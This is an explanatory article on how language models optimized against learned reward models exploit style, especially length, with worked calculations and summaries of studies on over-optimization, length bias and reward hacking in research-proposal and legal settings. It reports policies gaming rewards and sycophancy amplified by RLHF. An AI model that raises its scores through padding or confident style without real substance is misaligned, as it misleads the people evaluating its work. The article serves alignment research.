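# How optimized language models exploit style in learned reward models, and what this means for generating research proposals

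## Reward models, optimized policies, and what counts as style

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which text people will prefer. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its predictions to steer a language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first saw its results in ChatGPT. Developers use it because many of the qualities people want in text are hard to define. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. No answer key can settle which poem is better, so the only evidence is which one readers choose.

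Since 2025, researchers have also trained reward models on expert ratings, peer-review scores or citations, then optimized language models to write research ideas and proposals that score well. But a reward model's score depends on how a text is written as well as on what it contains. Length, a confident tone, tidy formatting and familiar phrases can all raise it, and optimization pushes a language model towards whatever raises the score.

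### Preference pairs and scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two texts written for the same prompt, with a label marking which one an annotator preferred. Annotators sometimes grade texts on a scale, but developers usually discard the strength of the preference. The label doesn't record the annotator's reason, so an answer chosen because it was correct is labeled the same way as one chosen because it was easy to skim.

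To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each text gets a single number, its score r. The probability that text A beats text B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 0.8 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 69%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 3.1 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

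The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token of a text into one number, the score. During training it scores both texts of a pair. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the text the annotator chose. The loss is small when the chosen text scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected text scores higher.

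Style can enter a reward model through its training loss. Suppose annotators pick the longer answer in 69% of pairs, and a reward model could detect only which text is longer. It would minimize its loss by scoring the longer text 0.8 higher, the difference that implies a 69% preference. A real reward model detects far more than length, but the loss does not discourage it from using length wherever length still helps to predict the label.

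Some preference models score one text at a time, and others compare two texts and pick a winner. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines the first kind as a function from a query and a response to a real number, and the second as a function from a query and two responses to 0 or 1. Models that compare texts are often LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models given both texts and instructions for judging them. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. The prompt lists depth and level of detail among the criteria but also instructs the judge not to let length influence the result, and it is hard to do both.

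*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes that a single score per text cannot capture cyclic preferences. If a panel prefers proposal A to B for its novelty, B to C for its feasibility and C to A for its clarity, no three scores can reproduce those choices, but a model that compares texts directly can. Scoring is much more convenient, though. Ranking 16 proposals takes 16 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, which developers then have to convert into win rates.

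### How a policy is optimized against the reward

The policy is the language model that developers are trying to improve. The simplest way to use a reward model on it is best-of-n, which draws n texts from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. If four proposals score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user sees only the one with 0.8. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, so its effect on style ends when the selection stops.

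Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that it becomes more likely to generate texts that the reward model scores highly. Without restraint, the policy can drift far from ordinary language, so developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward. This penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from its starting distribution. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective as the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

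That objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy multiplies the probability the starting policy gave each text by exp(reward/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two texts were equally likely at the start and one has a reward 0.8 higher. That text ends up 2.2 times as likely as the other with τ at 1, and about 55 times as likely with τ at 0.2. A small bias in the reward can therefore become a large difference in probability under optimization.

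Practical algorithms approach this solution in small steps. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a frozen copy of the starting policy to compute the KL penalty, and an additional network, the value function, to estimate how much reward to expect at each token. The advantage is the reward received minus the reward expected. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. PPO also clips its updates, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction.

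Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value function. The policy writes several texts for the same prompt, and each text's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For the four proposals above, the average is 0.575 and the standard deviation about 0.15, so the advantages are about −1.2, +1.5, +0.2 and −0.5. Scores of 0.54, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.55 would give exactly the same advantages. So if the proposals for a prompt are equal in substance and their scores differ only because of polish, polish determines the whole update for that prompt, however slight its effect on the score. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division because it favours prompts whose scores barely vary. He also notes that many training set-ups for maths and other reasoning tasks have switched off the KL penalty. That is reasonable when a program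 can check the answer, but riskier when someone reuses the same code with a learned reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so any stylistic bias in the labels passes directly to the policy.

### Substance, style and stylistic exploitation

The substance of an answer is its information and correctness, while the substance of a research idea is its problem, proposed mechanism, reasoning and testable claims. Style is everything that can change while the substance stays fixed, including length, tone, layout and phrasing. Stylistic exploitation occurs when a policy raises its reward by changing style without a matching gain in substance. The term does not imply intent, because training can produce this behaviour just by reinforcing confident phrasing that scored well.

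Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example of a change in style that leaves the content the same. One answer says in a sentence that the benefits of exercise include better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood. The other gives the same three benefits as a numbered list.

Other wording is harder to classify. Adding "to our knowledge, the first" to a proposal makes a claim about the literature that could be false, even though it looks like a flourish. Hedging is similar. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models by putting a short admission of uncertainty in front of otherwise identical answers. A good reward model, by its standard, should score a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, a hedged correct one at least as high as a hedged wrong one, and a hedged wrong one at least as high as a direct wrong one. A hedge should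 therefore lower the score a little when the answer is right and raise it a little when the answer is wrong. A reward model that gives hedging no weight discards information, and the failure to look for is a penalty on hedging whether or not the writer had grounds for doubt.

### Why a correlation is not enough

A correlation between reward and a stylistic feature such as length does not, on its own, show that a reward model is biased toward that feature. Longer answers often score higher, but they also tend to contain more steps, more examples and more of the relevant facts. A reward model that responded only to content would therefore still give longer answers higher scores on average.

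Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the causal effect of an attribute as how much the reward would change if that attribute of a text changed and everything else stayed the same. A counterfactual edit tries to create that situation by rewriting a text so that one stylistic feature changes and the substance does not. The reward model scores both versions, and any difference in score should come from the edit.

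*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that ideal counterfactual texts are intractable to generate and approximates them with rewrites by a language model. These rewrites also make changes that were not requested. Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They added spelling errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of starting with a vowel on a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero, but a simple comparison of average scores showed a penalty that grew as they added more errors.

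A single round of rewriting also failed, as one review shows. The original began with "It", contained misspellings and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also corrected the spelling, unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would wrongly credit the two-point rise to the new first letter. *RATE* instead rewrites the text a second time, returning the attribute in question to its original state, and compares the two rewrites. The second rewrite began with "It" again, kept the corrected spelling and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Across the experiment, this double rewriting gave an estimated effect near zero however many errors the reviews contained.

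Double rewriting produced much smaller estimates of length's effect on leading reward models than the comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. That conclusion needs some care, because their method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same, on average, in both rewriting directions, which fits spelling better than length. GPT-4o fixes typos in both directions, so the effect cancels. But a model tends to add material when lengthening a text and remove it when shortening one, and those errors do not cancel.

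An example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who also used double rewriting, shows how a rewrite meant to change only style can also change content. The base answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The version meant to be merely wordier mentions jogging and cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes, resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol. This version would be more useful to someone who wanted to start exercising. If a reward model scores it higher, we can't tell from this pair whether the padding or the advice raised the score.

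Mathematics partly avoids this problem, because correctness can be checked however long the solution is. For each problem in a set of grade-school maths questions, Fein and colleagues assembled a correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one, which averaged 477 words against 171 for the original. They then tested whether a reward model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one equally often when the correct one was short and when it was padded. Their standard allows a reward model's scores to depend on length, provided that verbosity alone does not make a wrong answer win. Research proposals have no answer key, so a person or another model has to confirm that a counterfactual edit preserved the idea.

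Even a perfect edit measures only the reward model's sensitivity. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how this sensitivity carries over to the behaviour of a policy trained on that reward.

### When rewarding style is not a mistake

Much of what is called style is valuable. In an appendix, Lambert rejects the complaint that RLHF is "just style transfer". He sees style as intertwined with information, and points out that retelling known stories well can produce bestselling books. He attributes the Llama 3 chat models' very strong results on Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, to their being more succinct and clever than their rivals. Users also often like longer, more complete answers, so a reward model that favours them partly reflects a real preference.

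Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 edited pairs per feature and counted how often the reward model disagreed with the majority. By this measure, an ideal reward model should choose the list-formatted version about as often as people do, even if that is most of the time. For list formatting, the reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of cases, the lowest rate among the five features they studied.

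Taste can still be a poor target for optimization. Lambert reports that padding answers became such a common way to get high scores that two automatic chatbot evaluations, AlpacaEval and WildBench, now correct for length. Alibaba's Qwen team found in 2023 that DPO improved their models' results in human preference tests but lowered their benchmark scores.

The gap between pleasing a reader and being right is wider for research proposals than for chatbot answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for help partly wants an answer that is easy to read. A proposal's value depends on what happens when someone runs the study, and a clear layout helps a reviewer find the central claim without making it more likely to be true. A reward model could therefore match reviewers' taste exactly and still be an unreliable guide to which study to fund. Clear writing by a human author may be evidence of clear thinking,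 but that evidence weakens once a policy can learn to produce clear writing without sound reasoning behind it.

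## Why optimization magnifies a small preference for style

A counterfactual edit measures how much a reward model's score changes when style changes. How far a policy drifts towards that style also depends on how much its outputs already vary in style. The GRPO example was an extreme case because polish determined the whole update. Usually substance and style both vary, and a short calculation covers that case.

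### Drift depends on variation as well as weight

Let s be the substance of a text and t the amount of some stylistic feature, each as a single number. Let the learned reward be

r = a·s + b·t

where a and b are the weights the reward model gives to each. Real reward models are messier, but researchers use similar simplifications. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, treats an LLM judge's score as true quality plus a bias term plus random noise. Assume too that s and t vary independently across the starting policy's texts, that both follow normal distributions, and that their standard deviations are σs and σt. Write λ for the strength of the KL penalty (the previous section used τ, which is easy to confuse with t).

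The KL-penalized optimum reweights each text by exp(r/λ). Because r is a sum, that factor splits into exp(a·s/λ) and exp(b·t/λ), and we can treat the two features separately. If we measure s from its starting average, its starting density is proportional to exp(−s²/2σs²). Multiplying by exp(a·s/λ) adds a·s/λ to the exponent, and completing the square gives

−s²/(2σs²) + a·s/λ = −(s − a·σs²/λ)²/(2σs²) + constant

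The right-hand side describes a normal distribution with the same spread as before and a higher average. The same steps work for t, so the averages move by

shift in s = a·σs²/λ

shift in t = b·σt²/λ

The drift is proportional to the reward model's weight on style and to the square of the standard deviation of style, so doubling the weight doubles the drift, while doubling the standard deviation quadruples it.

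With a = 1, b = 0.3, σs = 0.5, σt = 2 and λ = 1, average substance rises by 0.25 and average style by 1.2. The learned reward rises by 0.25 from substance and by 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 from style. Style therefore supplies 59% of the total gain of 0.61, even though its weight is less than a third of that of substance.

Under these assumptions, a developer could predict style's 59% share of the added reward before any training, by sampling texts from the starting policy and measuring how much of the variance in their scores comes from style. Substance contributes a²σs² = 0.25 to that variance and style contributes b²σt² = 0.36, which is 59% of the total. An audit that used only counterfactual edits would estimate b but not σt.

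### When style starts to cost quality

In this example, style has wasted some of the optimization without doing harm. If true quality were s, it would keep rising as λ fell. Quality declines only if a large amount of style reduces it. Suppose instead that true quality is s − 0.05t², with t measured from the starting policy's average. A little extra polish is then almost harmless, but a lot of it crowds out or obscures the content. The 0.05 is arbitrary and only for illustration.

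Write k for 1/λ, so that a larger k means stronger optimization. The average of t shifts by 1.2k while its spread stays the same, so the average of t² rises by 1.44k² and quality loses 0.05 × 1.44k² = 0.072k². The true gain is therefore

0.25k − 0.072k²

It peaks near k = 1.7 and is gone near k = 3.5. The learned reward gains 0.61k throughout.

| Strength k | Shift in substance | Shift in style | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true quality |
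|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 1.7 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 3.0 | 1.53 | 0.18 |
| 3.5 | 0.88 | 4.2 | 2.14 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 6.0 | 3.05 | −0.55 |

Over-optimization begins at k ≈ 1.7, beyond which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The learned reward rises in a straight line across all six rows, so a developer who watched only that would miss the decline. Substance also improves in every row, so the policy is writing better ideas at k = 5, but it has added so much style that the texts are worse than the ones it started with.

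The best true gain is very sensitive to both b and σt. Halving b to 0.15 moves the peak out to k ≈ 6.9 and raises the best true gain fourfold, from 0.22 to 0.87. Halving σt instead raises it sixteenfold, to about 3.5, because the quality loss grows with the square of the shift, which itself grows with the square of σt.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

Substance and style are rarely independent. If the starting policy's more elaborate proposals also tend to be its better ones, favouring either feature raises the other too. With a correlation of 0.5 between them and everything else as before, substance rises by 0.40 at k = 1 and style by 1.7. With a correlation of −0.5, substance rises by only 0.10. If the correlation is below about −0.83, average substance falls from the start, even though the reward model gives it a positive weight.

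The positive case may not hold under reinforcement learning. The formula reweights whole texts that the starting policy could already write, so it preserves the link between elaboration and quality. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, and it may not preserve that link if elaboration is easier to learn by itself.

Linearity can also fail, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a rule that needs neither linearity nor normal distributions. Under the KL-penalized optimum, the average of any bounded text feature changes by the feature's covariance with exp(r/λ) divided by the average of exp(r/λ), both taken over the starting policy's texts. When optimization is weak, this change is roughly k times the covariance between the feature and the reward. In the worked example, that covariance is b·σt² for style, which again gives 1.2. Best-of-n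 follows the same rule, with a power of each text's reward rank in place of exp(r/λ).

Under strong optimization the highest-scoring texts dominate the covariance, so the direction of drift can reverse. A flowery tone that lowers the average score might still spread if a few flowery texts score extremely high. For a feature that a text either has or lacks, the shift is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting policy's texts that have it. Reweighting therefore barely changes the frequency of a phrase that the starting policy almost never or almost always uses.

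Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction of drift on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Sycophancy is a fault of substance rather than style, but the rule covers any feature. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-n to a separate policy's responses. As n grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and less common on the others. This is good evidence for the predicted direction. The size of the drift is less certain, since the theory assumes unlimited preference data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum.

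The effect of optimization also depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed and whether they are related to quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the learned reward as true quality plus an error. They proved that if the error is independent of quality, and both are light-tailed (meaning extreme values are exponentially rare), then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no ceiling. This result does not apply to the worked example, because its error, 0.3t + 0.05t², and its true quality, which contains −0.05t², both depend on t. The texts with the most inflated scores are therefore also the ones whose quality style has lowered.

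Optimization can fail to improve texts even when the reward model's error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad texts exactly right but is noisy on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling texts whose errors happen to be large and positive, and under heavy optimization average quality returns to its starting level.

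Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, are worse. A policy could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally write a text that the reward model enormously overrates. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high with no improvement in true quality. A KL penalty wouldn't prevent this, because the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy could stay close to zero.

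Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to normal. They also searched for strings of tokens that would exploit one of the models. Using the best string 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms) and raised the reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models could differ. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits the influence of extreme rewards.

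### The original over-optimization experiments

Researchers measured a rise and fall like the one in the table before most of this theory existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI studied how hard one can optimize against a reward model before true quality drops. Using human judges would have required an enormous number of labels, so they replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labeled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained much smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

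They expressed the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Two curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β·log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. This makes the fit more convincing than if they had only matched existing data. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of optimization.

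The true gain in the worked example has the best-of-n form. The KL divergence is 0.305k², so d is about 0.55k and the true gain is d(0.45 − 0.24d). If the reward model gave style no weight, α would be 0.71 instead of 0.45, so a bias towards style can remove more than a third of the early improvement before any damage is visible. The match in form doesn't confirm the mechanism. The derivation is for the KL-penalized optimum that reinforcement learning is supposed to approach, but Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs followed the other curve.

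One of their examples shows over-optimization on a single prompt, a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which the gold model also scored well. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score almost four times the sponge's and a gold score below zero. The best of 30,000 was a description of potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results on individual prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

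Larger proxies did better. In best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, while β fell as proxies grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times over the same ones didn't. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the relationship.

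The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy started from a better position and gained less from optimization. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved along the curve but did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings. In the worked example, raising λ likewise only moves the policy back up the table.

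Gao and colleagues interpreted their results through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They attributed the slower early gain to noise in the proxy, since some of the optimization always selects for errors that happen to raise the score. They expected the eventual decline to come mainly from texts unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn to score longer answers higher everywhere. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would do, and later work measured this drift toward length directly.

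Gao and colleagues' set-up defines quality as whatever the gold model rewards, but the gold model had itself learned from human preferences. If the people behind those preferences favoured confident or well-formatted answers, the experiment would count a drift towards confidence and formatting as an improvement. They acknowledge that they did not capture any gap between labels and what people actually want. Their curves measure the errors that arise when a small model imitates a larger one imperfectly, so they leave out stylistic preferences the two models share.

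### Whether the curves still hold

In the most careful recent test, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) took up the question of data that the OpenAI experiments left open. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from responses to 1,000 prompts that people typed into Arena. They then optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimization.

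That peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80% for a square-root law and 57% for a straight line. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to choose between the two forms from that proxy's data. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, the square root of the logarithm fit better. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking.

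Aouad and colleagues explain this with a theoretical limit. If σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the KL divergence the policy may spend, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

gain in true quality ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the comparisons no longer contain enough information to support further improvement, and extra optimization risks exploiting the proxy. They recommend letting K grow only as fast as log(pM). Collecting more comparisons raises this ceiling slowly. Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 37%.

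This supports the older picture, but Aouad and colleagues did not repeat the older experiment or refit the two curves. They used best-of-n and a simulated version of the KL-penalized optimum, and left policy training and human preferences to future work. Their theory also assumes that comparisons reflect true quality, with some noise. When annotators themselves favour a style, more comparisons will teach the reward model that preference more accurately, so b in the worked example would not shrink. Ensembles of reward models don't solve the problem either, because their members can share failure modes (*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, 2026).

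The rise and fall is not universal, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward can also produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. A reward model whose only error is adding the same constant to every score still ranks texts perfectly, so optimizing against it does no harm. How far a policy can safely move also varies between models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed severe over-optimization, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion showed no immediate collapse at similar KL divergences from the starting policy.

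In recent training runs, reward has risen while answer quality fell. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, used GRPO and tracked three early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions. Reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy fell from 50% to 33% without improving first. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger pool of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and the answers contained more citations and legal jargon. In *MetaRubric* (2026), a model trained on medical questions earned steadily more reward from an LLM judge while a panel of evaluators scored it lower. Part of the reward was credit the judge gave for criteria the responses hadn't addressed.

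A better judge doesn't necessarily fix this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a policy trained against a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should include. Strong LLM judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model. Judges of the same class then compared the same answers without the rubric, on scales from 1 to 7. They rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall. These judges are also language models with stylistic biases of their own, but the pattern is close to the lower rows of the table, where the policy's gains on what the reward counts are smaller than its losses on what the reward leaves out.

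## Length

Length causes more trouble than any other stylistic feature. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the developers wanted, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists exploiting writing style, particularly length, as its most common form. In 2023 researchers repeatedly found reward models that scored longer answers higher, but by 2026 they had found several leading ones that scored longer answers lower on mathematics.

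### From a slight majority to much longer answers

A rater who can't check a complicated answer may take its length as a sign of thoroughness, so longer answers tend to win preference comparisons. The margin is small. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured it in three datasets:

- WebGPT has about 19,600 pairs of long answers to open questions, with labels from human annotators.
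- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forums of Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, all written by a language model. Instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" made one reply in each pair worse on purpose, so the label comes from the instruction and not from a reader.

For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then used PPO to optimize a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy against it. They compared policies on 500 new prompts per dataset, using a set of OpenAI models prompted to choose between two answers as simulated annotators.

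| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over starting policy: PPO on learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over starting policy: PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
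| Wins over starting policy: longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Length only weakly predicts which answer won, but the reward models relied on it heavily. Optimization then made answers longer, as the drift formula predicts for a feature that varies a lot between answers, and WebGPT answers more than doubled in length.

To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide. Answers within a bin are about equally long, so a rise in reward there must come from something else. They averaged these rises, weighting each bin by its number of answers, and divided by the total gain to get the share not due to length. On WebGPT that share was close to zero.

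The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell in the same length bins. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The Stack figure may be high because the starting answers were already near the length limit. The method also attributes to length the effect of everything that comes with it, including any useful information in the added sentences.

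### A reward that measures only length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. This reward contains no information about content. The policies trained on it nevertheless won about as often against the starting policy as the ones trained on a learned reward.

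A preference for longer text among the simulated annotators can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so something besides length had improved. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible, since repetitive filler is improbable under the starting policy and therefore heavily penalized, which pushes the policy to write more by describing more. When they removed the penalty, the win rates were 53%, 58% and 51%.

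The experiment shows that the learned reward models added little beyond a simple measure of length, at least as judged by these simulated annotators. It doesn't show that longer answers were worthless.

### Which interventions helped

Singhal and colleagues tried changing PPO by tripling the KL penalty, rescaling rewards, penalizing length, and leaving out answers above a length limit. These changes usually shortened the answers but never brought them back to their starting length. The resulting policies won 41% to 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. The length penalty worked only on RLCD. In the other two settings, training with it failed to raise the reward.

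Changing the preference data had more effect, though not reliably. One such change, balancing, discards pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. On Stack, balancing lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained on the balanced reward wrote shorter answers than the starting policy (148 tokens against 203) and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, and the new policy beat standard PPO 44% of the time. Balancing also made the reward models less accurate. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance.

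Only one intervention lowered the correlation without reducing accuracy. Singhal and colleagues added artificial pairs in which an answer to the prompt, even one that had lost its original comparison, beat an answer to an unrelated prompt. These pairs have nothing to do with length. They probably helped by giving the reward model another easy and more legitimate feature to learn, which is whether the answer addresses the question. The resulting policies won 49%, 58% and 44% of comparisons with standard PPO, so this intervention also did not work in every case.

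The training records suggest why the length bias is so persistent. For most pairs, the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers stayed near zero throughout training. A few pairs had large gaps, and in most of those the preferred answer was longer. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored a longer, rejected answer higher. The model may therefore learn to favor length from a few easy pairs and apply that rule to pairs it can't otherwise judge.

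Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a similar pattern in a reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They scored 4,000 outputs from a policy that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, and the score rose strongly with length, though better content could explain part of the rise. To correct this, they trained a second, much smaller model alongside the reward model, adding random noise to the smaller model's input so that it could learn little except crude features such as length. They applied the preference loss to the two models' combined output, intending the small model to absorb the length signal, and discarded the small model before PPO.

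### Newer reward models that penalize length

The most informative recent test is the grade-school maths experiment by Fein and colleagues, which uses short correct, padded correct and wrong solutions. They tested five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training procedure but start from different language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a small language model that predates today's chatbots.

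| Reward model | Picks correct over wrong, correct one short | Picks correct over wrong, correct one padded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of the same length. It looked accurate only when the correct solution was almost three times as long, so it was mostly measuring length. The four newer models could distinguish them, but padding made them less accurate. The AllenAI model scored the short wrong solution above the long correct one on 44% of questions, compared with 19% when the correct solution was short.

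Under Fein and colleagues' standard, a reward model may penalize padding mildly, but not so much that it ranks a wrong answer first. Some caution is still needed, because a language model wrote the padded versions and may have introduced small errors that a good reward model should penalize.

### How removing a length bias can reverse it

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to data curation. The developers of the newer reward models had filtered their preference data to remove the advantage of verbose answers. Fein and colleagues didn't train models with and without this filtering, so their explanation is an inference, but a short calculation shows that it is plausible.

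Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of pairs only because longer answers more often contain better content. When two answers have equally good content, each wins half the time. A developer mistakes the 60% for bias and discards a third of the pairs that the longer answer won. Out of every 100 original pairs, this leaves 40 wins for the longer answer and 40 for the shorter one, so the data looks neutral.

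Among 100 of the pairs with equal content, the longer answer won 50. The filter keeps about 33 of those wins and all 50 of the shorter answer's, so the longer answer wins only 40% of the pairs that remain. A reward model that fits the filtered data perfectly will score the longer answer about 0.41 lower than a shorter answer with the same content. In general, keeping a fraction f of the longer answer's wins adds log f, a negative number, to its log-odds of winning.

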